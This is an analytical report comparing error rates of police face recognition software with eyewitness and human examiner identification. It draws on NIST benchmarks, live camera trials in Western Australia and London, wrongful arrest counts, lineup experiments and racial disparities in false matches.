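Software also misses fewer people at strict thresholds than it used to. In 2021, Grother and colleagues set the threshold so that only one mugshot search in 1,000 returned a stranger, and the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people who were in the database. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at the same setting on one of NIST's test sets. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised a top ranking in August 2026.

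### Blurred, hidden and old faces

A detective's probe image may be worse than any image in the NIST collections. The software resizes every face to the same small grid of pixels, but enlarging a face that is only 20 pixels wide in the original video adds no detail, so the template reflects only what the camera captured. A hood or a mask hides more of the face. The right person's similarity score falls, and in a large gallery a stranger may score higher.

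Critics led by Canmetin have argued that NIST's images are "overly ideal" compared with real conditions. NIST replies that its tests find many false positives even with good pictures, especially for some groups of people. It agrees that poor pictures raise the miss rate, but says they may raise or lower the false positive rate depending on the algorithm. As of December 2025, NIST said that this effect "remains to be fully characterized".

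NIST's answer works for a search with a threshold, because a blurred face often scores low against everybody and the software may return nothing. In a search without a threshold, the critics have the stronger argument. The software must rank somebody first, so whenever it fails to rank the culprit first, it ranks an innocent person first. Going from mugshots to kiosk pictures therefore raises the share of searches that put an innocent person first from about 1 in 1,000 to about 39 in 1,000, even if every culprit is in the gallery.

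Old gallery photographs reduce accuracy less than one might expect. Grother and colleagues searched for 3.1 million adults using 10.3 million newer photographs, some taken 18 years after the original. Ageing raised the miss rate much more than enlarging the gallery did, but the best algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four. By 2023 the best software missed about one person in 400 when mugshots were at least 12 years apart.

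But both mugshots in that test were good. In a real case, the probe may be blurred, the face half hidden and the database photograph ten years old, all at once. NIST mostly tests these problems one at a time, so its results do not show how much accuracy falls when they occur together.

### Larger databases

Adding people to the database barely raises the miss rate. In the 2023 results, the miss rate without a threshold was 0.08% with 1.6 million mugshots and 0.10% with 12 million. False positives are more sensitive to database size, because each extra face is another chance for a stranger to match.

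Grother and colleagues ran 331,201 searches for people who were not in a gallery of 12 million, which amounts to almost 4 trillion comparisons between strangers. At one point on their 2021 curve, the false positive rate was 0.25%, so about 828 searches returned somebody. That is one false match in about 5 billion comparisons.

At that rate, about one in 290 searches for a person who isn't in the database would return a stranger, if the database were the size of the UK's Police National Database, which has 16.5 million facial records. That estimate is for good mugshots and a strict threshold. It is also an average, and the rate varies widely with race, sex and age.

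Some products adjust their scores to the size or contents of the gallery so that false positives do not increase as it grows. But the score for two photographs then depends on who else is in the database, so an expert who repeats the search a year later, after the police have added more people, may get a different score for the same two photographs.

A larger gallery also makes the human reviewer's job harder in a way that error rates don't measure, even if the software works as well as before. The most similar stranger among 16 million people will usually look more like the culprit than the most similar stranger among 10,000.

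### When the culprit is not in the database

The investigative miss rate covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. Police do not know how many of their searches are for someone in the gallery, just as they do not know how many of their lineups contain the culprit. A first-time offender may have no police photograph and so be missing from a mugshot database.

The table below shows how much this matters in 1,000 hypothetical searches, using the best 2023 miss rates for kiosk pictures. The last column assumes that the 0.3% false positive rate holds and ignores any strangers who appear alongside the right person.

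| Searches in which the culprit is in the gallery | Right person on top, no threshold | Innocent person on top, no threshold | Right person returned, with threshold | Innocent person returned, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | 865 | 135 | 857 | 0.3 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 481 | 519 | 476 | 1.5 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 96 | 904 | 95 | 2.7 |

Face recognition software may rank the culprit first in 96% of searches when the culprit is in the database. If half the culprits are missing from the database, the top-ranked face will be an innocent person's in more than half of all searches. If only a tenth of culprits are in it, the top face will be wrong about nine times out of ten. The reviewer should reject most of these wrong faces, but NIST's scores do not include the reviewer's decisions.

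The table also gives good reason to use a threshold. In the middle row, a threshold removes 517 of the 519 innocent people and loses only five of the 481 culprits. But the benefit depends heavily on the product. With Neurotechnology's 2023 miss rates, a threshold would lose about 95 of 475 culprits in the same row.

Police still have a reason to resist a threshold. Grother and colleagues found thousands of mugshot searches in which the software ranked the right person first but gave a low score. A threshold would have discarded those leads. Detectives with no other leads may prefer a doubtful one to none, which is reasonable if they treat it as doubtful.

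### Edited pictures and lowered thresholds

Operators also edit some probe images before searching. Brightening a dark picture brings out detail that the camera recorded, but copying the visible half of a face over the hidden half, or asking an AI tool to fill in the missing part, adds detail that the camera did not record. The software cannot distinguish recorded features from invented ones, so it will look for people who resemble the invented ones too. NIST's collections contain no faces edited this way, so its error rates do not apply to them.

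Operators can also lower the match threshold when a search returns nothing. This doesn't change whether the culprit is in the database, but it allows more strangers to count as matches. Suppose 500 of 1,000 searches are for people who are not in the database. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, about one or two of those 500 searches return an innocent person. If the operator lowers the threshold until the rate is 10%, 50 do.

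NIST warns that a threshold's meaning often changes from one version of a product to the next, so a police force that installs an update and keeps the old number may loosen its threshold without knowing. NIST also notes that developers often recommend thresholds from their own internal trials, whose mix of people may differ from the mix the police search.

### Live cameras in Western Australia and London

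Live cameras produce better field data than searches after a crime, because an officer can often check an alert on the spot by asking the person who they are. Western Australia's police finished a five-month trial on 31 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, counts 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments. Police reported 122 arrests and nine wrong alerts. NEC supplied the software, according to McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (2026), and a person reviewed each alert, according to *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a page by another vendor, CaraComp.

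Police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces, or about one in 153,000. The rate per alert requires the total number of alerts, which EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives as 292. Nine out of 292 is 3.08%, or one in 32. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) printed the two rates side by side. To get from one to the other, multiply by the number of faces scanned for each alert:

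$$\frac{9}{292} \;=\; \frac{9}{1{,}380{,}882} \times \frac{1{,}380{,}882}{292} \;=\; 0.00065\% \times 4{,}729 \;\approx\; 3.1\%$$

Civil Liberties Australia disputed how police had calculated the rate. It also objected that police had scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever", a complaint that does not depend on the error rate.

London's Metropolitan Police recorded a lower rate in 2024–25 on both measures.

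| | London, 2024–25 | Western Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts per face | About 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts per alert | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The error rates per face differ about twofold, which could be chance with only nine or ten errors on each side. The roughly sixfold difference in errors per alert is too large to be chance and comes mostly from the number of correct alerts. London's cameras recognised someone on the watchlist about once in 1,450 faces, and Western Australia's about once in 4,900. Western Australia's police may have had a shorter watchlist, scanned crowds with fewer wanted people in them, or missed more of those who were there.

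Western Australia's own figures show that the share of alerts that are false depends on the crowd being scanned. Three operations at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. At the trial's average false-alert rate per face, one or two of those 15 would have been false, or about 10%. The same calculation gives about 3% for all the other deployments. An alert at the fair therefore deserves less trust than one elsewhere, although the software is the same.

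The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said none of the nine false alerts led to an arrest or a complaint, though each led to an interaction with the police. A correct alert doesn't necessarily lead to an arrest either, since officers also used the alerts to approach 146 registered sex offenders and to find 10 people for welfare checks. EconoTimes noted that the links between the alerts and the 122 arrests were unspecified, so dividing 122 by 292 would not give a reliable success rate.

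London's figures allow a rough check on the benchmark. If its watchlist in 2024–25 had about 18,000 people, as in 2026, then checking three million faces against it took 54 billion comparisons, and ten false alerts is one in 5.4 billion. NIST's 2021 mugshot figure was one in about 5 billion. The software and thresholds were different, so the closeness is partly coincidence, but the low false positive rates in NIST's tests seem achievable on the street when police set a high threshold.

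The miss rate may be quite different from the false alert rate, because a police force could get an excellent false alert rate by setting the match threshold so high that the system misses most wanted people. Police can't count the wanted people the system failed to recognise, so measuring misses requires sending volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist past the cameras, as the UK's National Physical Laboratory has done.

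These are good results, but they have little bearing on the choice between software and eyewitnesses. Live cameras search for people on a watchlist, whose names the police already know. An eyewitness helps when police do not know who committed the crime. To use software for that purpose, police search a large database after the event, often without a threshold. Live searches have better error figures, but they are also easier because the watchlist is much smaller.

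### Nine wrongful arrests

In the United States, the public evidence of error in face recognition searches after a crime is mostly the nine wrongful arrests that the Federation of American Scientists had counted by March 2026. The country has no official register of these cases. They become public when somebody sues, complains publicly or attracts a journalist's attention, so nine is a minimum.

The people most likely to be missing from the list are those who never learned that software was involved. An arrest report may say only that a witness identified the suspect, without mentioning that a face recognition search had put the suspect in the lineup. The list counts only arrests, so it leaves out people whom detectives questioned and released, or watched and then dropped. Someone who pleaded guilty to a crime they did not commit might never appear either.

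Nobody knows how many searches US police have run. The nine known arrests would be one in about 11,000 searches if police had run 100,000, and one in about 1.1 million if they had run ten million. The range is wider still because an unknown share of arrests never became public.

The eyewitness record has the same defect. Roughly 260 DNA exonerations involved a mistaken witness, but nobody counted the total number of eyewitness identifications. Comparing these 260 cases with the nine involving software doesn't show that software is safer, because the larger number covers a much longer period and a procedure that police have probably used far more often.

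It would be just as unsound to conclude from nine arrests in a few years that face recognition is worse than eyewitness identification. Reporters and civil liberties lawyers look out for face recognition arrests, but few people would write about an ordinary arrest after a witness picked the wrong photograph. Some cases also involve both kinds of error, because the software found an innocent person and a witness then picked that person from a lineup.

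Nine known arrests do not show that human reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. Searches without a threshold must very often put innocent people at the top of the list, as the 1,000 hypothetical searches did. Reviewers and detectives may reject nearly all of these people, or they may pursue many of them in investigations that seldom become public.

### The missing measurement

A regulator most needs to know what share of police searches return an innocent person whom officers then investigate. A force could estimate this by logging every search, including those that produced no lead, and recording whether the reviewer passed a name to detectives, what the detectives did with it and how the case ended. Some of the people investigated would be cleared because they were in another city or in jail at the time of the crime, but other cases would stay uncertain, as some do after a lineup.

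A police force could also mix test pictures of volunteers into its reviewers' ordinary work, with only some of the volunteers in the database. If a reviewer chose a match for a volunteer who was not in the database, the force would know the choice was wrong, much as it does when a witness picks a filler. This would measure the accuracy of the software and the reviewer together on realistic pictures, but it would not show how thoroughly detectives check a lead before making an arrest.

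## On the same task, do people or software make fewer mistakes?

Software did better than witnesses in what appears to be the only experiment that gave both the same lineups. When comparing photographs, software does better than untrained people, about as well as trained examiners, and worse than teams in forensic laboratories.

### Witnesses and software on the same lineups

Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2024), in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, showed 237 people six videos of real robberies, break-ins and purse snatchings. The culprit's face was in view for 8.5 seconds on average. Three videos were clear and three were not. After each video, participants did an unrelated task for about 75 seconds and then saw six photographs at once. They picked someone or said the culprit was not there, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

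Some lineups contained the culprit's police photograph. In the others, the researchers replaced it with a photograph of an innocent suspect, the person whose face volunteers had rated most similar to the culprit's.

The researchers gave the same videos and photographs to FaceNet, an open-source system that Google published in 2015. For each video frame, FaceNet calculated the distance between the culprit's face and each photograph in the lineup, where a shorter distance means a closer resemblance. The researchers counted the closest photograph as the software's choice.

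| | People, clear video | Software, clear video | People, unclear video | Software, unclear video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the guilty suspect | 34% | 43% | 24% | 39% |
| Picked the innocent suspect | 15% | 11% | 28% | 15% |
| Suspect-identification accuracy if half of suspects are guilty | 69% | 80% | 46% | 72% |

The last row is calculated with Bayes' rule. On unclear video, people picked the innocent suspect more often than the guilty one, so police would have done better to ignore their choices.

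Raw percentages can mislead, because a cautious witness picks fewer suspects, both guilty and innocent. The researchers therefore also drew an ROC curve for people and for software. They first counted only the most confident identifications and plotted the share of guilty suspects picked against the share of innocent suspects picked. Then they added the next most confident identifications and plotted again, until all of them were included. For the software, they used a short distance in place of high confidence. A steep curve means many guilty suspects were picked for every innocent one.

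The researchers summarised each curve by its partial area, which is the area under it up to a cutoff *F* on the innocent-suspect axis:

$$\text{partial area} = \int_0^{F} H(f)\,df$$

Here *H*(*f*) is the share of guilty suspects picked when the share of innocent suspects picked is *f*. The curves stop at different points, and comparing them beyond the end of the shorter one would be unfair, so a cutoff is needed. For all six videos together, the cutoff *F* was 13.4%. A perfect witness would score 0.134, and a witness who could not tell guilty from innocent would score 0.009. The software scored 0.072 and the people 0.021.

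That gap is 3.26 times its standard error, a ratio called *Z*, and chance alone rarely produces a *Z* above 2 or 3. *Z* was 2.80 on clear video and 5.81 on unclear video. *Z* measures how certain a gap is, not how large, so the higher value doesn't mean that the software's lead was larger on unclear video. The lead in partial area was smaller on unclear video (0.027 against 0.012) than on clear video (0.061 against 0.022). The lead in suspect-identification accuracy was larger on unclear video, at 26 percentage points compared with about 10 on clear video.

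The size of the software's lead is also in doubt because two of its figures are inconsistent. Dividing a partial area by its cutoff gives the average height of the curve, which for the software on clear video is 0.061 ÷ 0.111, or 55%. But the curve's highest point should be 43%, the share of guilty suspects the software picked overall, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Either one figure is wrong or the researchers calculated them on different bases. The software was ahead on both measures, so the existence of its lead is more certain than the size.

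### How far the result reaches

The experiment had 237 people but only six culprits. Scoring the software on many frames of the same face adds little evidence, because software that recognises someone in one frame will probably recognise them in the next. Its performance varied from video to video, and six other videos could have given quite a different result.

FaceNet, which was already old in 2024, had scored as high as 99.6% on a standard set of test photographs, but it chose the guilty suspect in only 43% of cases when the crime video was clear. The current commercial products that NIST tests would probably do better.

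The small lineup, on the other hand, made the software's task much easier than a police search of millions of faces. The software had to tell the culprit from only five or six other people, and volunteers had rated even the most similar of them only about 17 to 35 out of 100 for resemblance. FaceNet's very closest matches were always correct in this test, but they may not be in a larger search. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that police could give priority to such matches, but only after other researchers have repeated the test with other systems and videos.

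The people worked from memory, while the software worked from the picture itself. The researchers acknowledge that this put the people at a disadvantage, but for a regulator it is not a flaw, since real witnesses also work from memory. The study was less realistic in showing participants the crime through the camera, because a real witness often has a better view than the camera.

These witnesses also did worse than most. In *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, Fitzgerald, Rubínová and colleagues (2025) tested 1,584 people on videos of 231 culprits. When the culprit was in the lineup, people identified him or her 59% of the time, compared with 34% and 24% in the six-video experiment. FaceNet might also have done better on those videos, but nobody has published that comparison.

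No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a modern product. The closest recent work is a study by Ahmed Abbasi and colleagues, which Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute publicised in July in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026). The study compared 4,000 people's judgements of how similar faces look with those of commercial and open-source software. People and software usually agreed, and people with a natural gift for faces agreed with the software at least 15% more often. Abbasi concludes that the best software is "as good as the best human experts" and that many people are poor at recognising faces.

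This is weak evidence about lineups. Agreement with software shows skill only if the software is right, and the study did not measure how often witnesses or software identified an innocent person as the culprit.

### People who compare photographs

People often make mistakes when they compare a picture of the culprit with a photograph of a suspect, even though this sounds easier than remembering a face. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) collected untrained people's scores on standard tests. When both photographs were good and taken in the same session, people were right 90% of the time. When the photographs were taken months apart and one was an ordinary student ID picture, they were right 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

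Merino and colleagues then tested 100 people on blurrier pictures, using pairs chosen to be difficult. They measured blur by the number of pixels between the eyes. According to forensic guidance, face recognition software works best with 64 to 128. People were right 51% of the time at 10 pixels and 36% at 5 pixels, but their average confidence was still 77% and 71%. A detective who feels sure about a face in a distant security video may therefore be guessing.

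Checking faces every day does not seem to make people much better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and in a second test they did no better than students.

A year later, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists like those in a police search. Software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight that looked most like an applicant. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant in half of the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or say it was not there.

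| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained people, mostly students | 47.6% |
| 24 passport staff who review such lists at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Somebody who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the students and the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Length of service made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners missed the applicant's photograph as often as the others did, but they did better overall because they picked the wrong person less often. Picking the wrong person is the error that matters most to an innocent suspect. With only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

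Examiners make more mistakes when they review longer lists of faces. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to Australian government staff who worked as face examiners. According to a summary by Argueta and colleagues, examiners with longer lists found the right person less often and chose a wrong one more often. Better software can also lead to more mistakes. In an experiment by Clothier and colleagues, also described by Argueta and colleagues, newer software filled the lists with more convincing strangers, and examiners made more mistakes of both kinds.

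### Examiners, super-recognisers and laboratories

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports the widest comparison of experts with software. The study used a proficiency test for forensic laboratories, which has 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Participants rated each pair on an 11-point scale, from extremely strong support for "different people" to extremely strong support for "same person".

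The score is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen pair of images of the same person higher than a randomly chosen pair of images of two different people. Guessing gives 50%. The score equals the full area under an ROC curve, and it allows a fair comparison with software because software also rates each pair.

| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 106 novices (65 London police officers and 41 students) | 76.2% |
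| 10 open-source face recognition systems | 87.6% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 16 trained forensic examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories, each answering as a team | 97.4% |

The differences among super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces), the examiners and the software were small enough to be due to chance, but the laboratories' lead was too large to be explained that way.

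The super-recognisers and examiners had equal scores but made different mistakes. In nearly a third of their errors, the super-recognisers confidently declared that two strangers were the same person. The examiners made no such errors, and they answered "inconclusive" for 9% of pairs, against 0.3% for the super-recognisers. Towler and colleagues therefore recommend super-recognisers for watching crowds or screening search results, and examiners for evidence in court. They would probably recommend the same uses for any software that, like the super-recognisers, has a good average but is sometimes confidently wrong.

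The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, an average of 26 minutes each. At that speed, one examiner working full time would need more than 200 years to compare a picture with a million photographs.

### Reviewers checking the software's mistakes

In police work, reviewers see faces that software has already selected as similar. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people catch the software's false matches. They took pairs of strangers that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar and grouped the pairs by the strictest matching threshold each would pass. 801 untrained people each judged 12 pairs, nine of strangers and three of the same person, without knowing the software's results.

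The reviewers caught most of the software's false matches but did worst on the most convincing ones, wrongly accepting 8.5% of those that pass only a loose threshold and 21% of those that pass a strict one. The photographs were all of passport quality, so reviewers would probably do worse with security footage. At the strictest setting, their error rate varied nearly twofold depending on the algorithm, although the four algorithms were about equally accurate.

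Reviewers also failed to recognise a third of the true pairs, all of which had passed the software's strictest threshold. These were the hardest true pairs, and three-quarters of the pairs reviewers saw showed two different people, which may have made them too ready to answer "different".

Stricter thresholds still leave fewer false matches after human review, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of those that remain. A threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches per million comparisons, and about 85 would get past the reviewers. A threshold that wrongly matches one in 100,000 produces 10, and about two would get past them.

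The National Academies' example of a 1% reviewer error rate was optimistic compared with these results. With an 8.5% error rate, a reviewer who judged ten such faces independently would have a 59% chance of accepting at least one.

### When two judgements beat one

People and software can do better together than either does alone. The 2018 study *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* found that the newest of four algorithms scored above the median forensic examiner. Combining the leading algorithm's scores with one examiner's ratings gave perfect accuracy on the test, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). The test was small, so the combination may still make mistakes elsewhere.

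A person rates a pair of photographs on a scale, and the software independently scores the same pair. The researchers then rescale the software's score to match the person's scale and average the two.

Combining human and software judgements works because people and software make different mistakes. In Towler and colleagues' test, the pairs of strangers that the software rated most similar tended to look less alike to people, so a better judgement from one often offsets an error by the other. Combining two software systems helped less, probably because developers train them on similar pictures.

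Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, worked out when partnerships between people and face recognition software fail. They paired the software with each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, on 84 pairs of photographs. The software alone scored 0.947 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Average score | Lowest score |
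|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Software combined with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
| Software combined only with people of similar accuracy, otherwise alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Pairing each person with the software raised average accuracy, but about a quarter of the pairs did worse than the software alone. The gain depended on how close the person's accuracy was to the software's. A person who scored at least 0.855, or no more than 0.092 below the software, could still improve the result. People who scored lower usually made it worse.

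The researchers measured the benefit on the same people they had used to choose the 0.092 limit, so the limit may not hold exactly elsewhere. The general pattern held in a second test with 184 people and different software. The limit would probably be tighter for today's best products, because a person can add little to software that is nearly perfect.

Most police procedures do not meet these conditions. A force seldom knows how accurate each reviewer is, and a reviewer who sees the software's candidate first is not giving an independent opinion. To get the benefit, a force could test its reviewers, have them rate each pair before seeing the software's score, and leave out those who lowered accuracy.

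### Which human is the baseline?

The score that software has to beat depends on who would otherwise compare the faces. If a detective would compare a security picture with a suspect's photograph, the baseline is an untrained person, because the London officers in the novice group had no professional experience of comparing faces. If a court case depends on the comparison, the baseline should be a forensic examiner or a laboratory, and beating a detective is not enough to show that software can replace either.

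The table compares each possible baseline with software on the same task. The photograph tests used open-source software from 2023 or earlier, so a good commercial product might do better. There is no software score to compare with the passport staff's, because software produced the lists they reviewed.

| Human baseline | Shared task | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, clear video | Six-person lineup | 34% of guilty and 15% of innocent suspects picked | 43% and 11% |
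| Witness, unclear video | Six-person lineup | 24% of guilty and 28% of innocent suspects picked | 39% and 15% |
| Police officer or student without training | 20 pairs of photographs | 76% | 88% |
| Super-recogniser | 20 pairs of photographs | 88% | 88% |
| Trained forensic examiner | 20 pairs of photographs | 91% | 88% |
| Forensic laboratory team | 20 pairs of photographs | 97% | 88% |
| Passport review staff | Lists of eight faces | 48% | No score |

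## Which groups are misidentified more often, by people and by software?

Witnesses make more mistakes with faces of another race than with faces of their own, so which group is most at risk depends on the witness's race. Most face recognition software makes more false matches among women than men, and among African and Asian people than white Europeans, regardless of who runs the search. The ratio between groups' error rates is often far larger for software than for witnesses. The difference in percentage points can be larger or smaller, depending mostly on where police set the threshold for a match.

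### The cross-race effect

People have more difficulty recognising faces of another race, which psychologists call the cross-race effect. In the usual experiment, volunteers study faces of their own race and another, then see those faces mixed with new ones and say which they have seen before. Meissner and Brigham (2001) combined 39 articles covering nearly 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen if it was of their own race. They were 1.56 times as likely to wrongly say they had seen a new face if it was of another race, the kind of mistake that can implicate an innocent suspect. Lee and Penrod (2022) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of about 160 articles.

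The usual explanation for why people misidentify faces of other races more often is that they have had less practice with them. People learn to notice the features that distinguish the faces around them, and those features may be less useful for telling other faces apart. But contact with other races explained only about 2% of the variation in Meissner and Brigham's data. Racial attitudes did not predict the effect, so a witness without prejudice can still make this mistake.

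A rough calculation shows how the effect could change lineup results. In the Ayala experiment on viewing distance, participants picked the culprit 59% of the time, and an innocent suspect had about a 7% chance of being picked. Suppose those rates apply when the witness and the suspect are of the same race. Dividing the first by 1.4 and multiplying the second by 1.56 gives 42% and 11% for a suspect of another race. If half of all suspects are guilty, the share of identified suspects who are innocent rises from about 10% to about 20%. The multipliers come from memory tests with long series of faces, so they may not carry over exactly to lineups.

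Witnesses seem to be partly aware that they are worse at recognising faces of other races. Nguyen, Pezdek and Wixted (2017) reanalysed four recognition experiments and found that, at any level of confidence, people were about as accurate with other-race faces as with own-race faces, unless they were doing no better than guessing. So police who record a witness's confidence immediately should already capture some of the extra risk of misidentification.

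Field data point the same way but are weaker evidence. Behrman and Davey (2001) found in California police files that witnesses picked the suspect from a photo lineup 60% of the time when the suspect was of their own race and 45% when not. Nobody knows which suspects were guilty, so the files can't show whether witnesses picked innocent suspects of another race more often than innocent suspects of their own.

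The Innocence Project reports that about 42% of the DNA exonerations with a mistaken witness involved a cross-race identification. Whether that is disproportionate depends on the share of all identifications that are cross-race, which nobody has counted. Cross-race identifications would be about three times as likely as others to end in a DNA exoneration if that share were 20%, but equally likely if it were 42%.

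Black witnesses also have more trouble recognising white faces, but the effect need not harm both groups equally. The 2021 census of England and Wales recorded 81.7% of people as white and 4.0% as Black. If witnesses were drawn at random from that population, 96% of Black suspects and 18% of white suspects would have a witness of another race. At the rates above, witnesses would pick the suspect in about 10.8% of lineups with an innocent Black suspect and 7.7% of those with an innocent white suspect. The true difference is probably smaller, because people tend to live and socialise with others of their own race, so real witnesses are not a random sample.

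### What NIST found in 2019 and finds now

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) compared the error rates of many products across race, sex and age. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by a factor of less than three.

With good visa-style photographs, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people and least common for Eastern Europeans, but several Chinese products had few false positives on East Asian faces. With US police photographs, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and elevated for Black and Asian Americans. Women had higher rates than men, though sex mattered less than race. Children and elderly people had higher rates than other adults.

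Many products still have large differences between groups. NIST publishes a demographic table for database searches and updated its guide to the table in December 2025. The test searches for men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia, using the same threshold for everyone. In one result, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives per search as Eastern European women. In another, West African women had about 19 times as many. In other results, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable.

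*Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June (Grother, 2026), gives more recent figures. Each product's threshold was set so that about one search in 500 for an Eastern European woman returned a stranger. At that setting, one product returned a stranger in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women. The presentation also reports that a 2023 Innovatrics product, when comparing just two photographs, falsely matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

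Misses also vary with age. When Clearview AI's 2024 software searched for people whose database photograph was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men, because teenagers' faces change quickly. Grother notes that some other products did much better.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin, but one US case fits the pattern. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Differences in the software's accuracy between groups could explain the higher rates, but so could poorer pictures or a different watchlist in those stores.

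### Training data and image quality

A search uses one threshold for everybody, so a group has more false positives if the software tends to give its members higher scores when comparing them with strangers. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives one possible cause, too few photographs of the group in the training data. The Chinese products' results fit this explanation, although NIST did not inspect anyone's training data. The software produces these false positives even when the photographs it compares are excellent.

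Misses depend much more on the photograph. A camera loses detail when it underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. It also loses detail when a shop has not adjusted it for very tall or very short customers, because it photographs their faces at an angle.

Very poor pictures may also cause false positives. One of Grother's slides shows that software can give two strangers a high score when a picture is only 32 by 24 pixels, and another shows that false matches rise as people turn their heads away from the camera. If a group appears more often in bad footage, its members could face a higher risk of a false match, even from software that treats all groups alike on good photographs.

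### Who is in the gallery

A group's false positives also depend on how many of its members are in the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for software that compares the probe with each gallery photograph separately:

$$\text{false positive rate for group } i \;\approx\; \sum_j \text{FMR}_{ij}\, n_j$$

Here *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery, and FMR<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that the software falsely matches one person from group *i* with one from group *j*. The approximation holds when the result is small. Multiplying the result by the number of searches for people from group *i* who are not in the gallery gives that group's expected number of false positives.

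Grother works through an example with a gallery of 100,000 people from two groups who never match each other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False positive rate per search | 20% | 0.8% |
| False positives in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

The software is 100 times as likely to confuse two people from group A as two people from group B, but group A has only 25 times as many false positives because the gallery contains a quarter as many people from group A. If the false match rates were equal, group B would have four times as many false positives as group A.

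The same arithmetic applies to NIST's current table, which uses a gallery of 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Compared with Eastern European women, East Asian women's 200-fold excess of false matches falls to about 60-fold per comparison, while West African women's 19-fold excess rises to about 50-fold. Adjusting for gallery size therefore removes most of the roughly tenfold difference between the two results. This assumes that false matches occur only within each group, which is roughly but not exactly true.

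NIST therefore warns against applying its table to other galleries. The formula also fails for products that adjust their scores to the gallery. NIST says this adjustment can reduce differences between groups.

### Two British tests

Britain's National Physical Laboratory has run the most useful tests for police, because it examined the software they use. In 2023 it tested the NEC software of the London and South Wales forces on about 400 volunteers. A police summary, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports no variation between groups in searches after a crime. For live cameras, it reports settings at which the differences between groups are not statistically significant. An imbalance appeared only at thresholds below about 0.6, where the software falsely matched Black people more often. London's 2026 threshold of 0.64 is above that level. But a high threshold produces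 very few false matches to compare, so a test with 400 people could easily miss a modest difference.

The second test is less reassuring. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software that every UK police force uses to search the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Their pictures were good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

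When the volunteer was in the gallery and the search had no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. The table shows how often the software returned a stranger.

| Threshold | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
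| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
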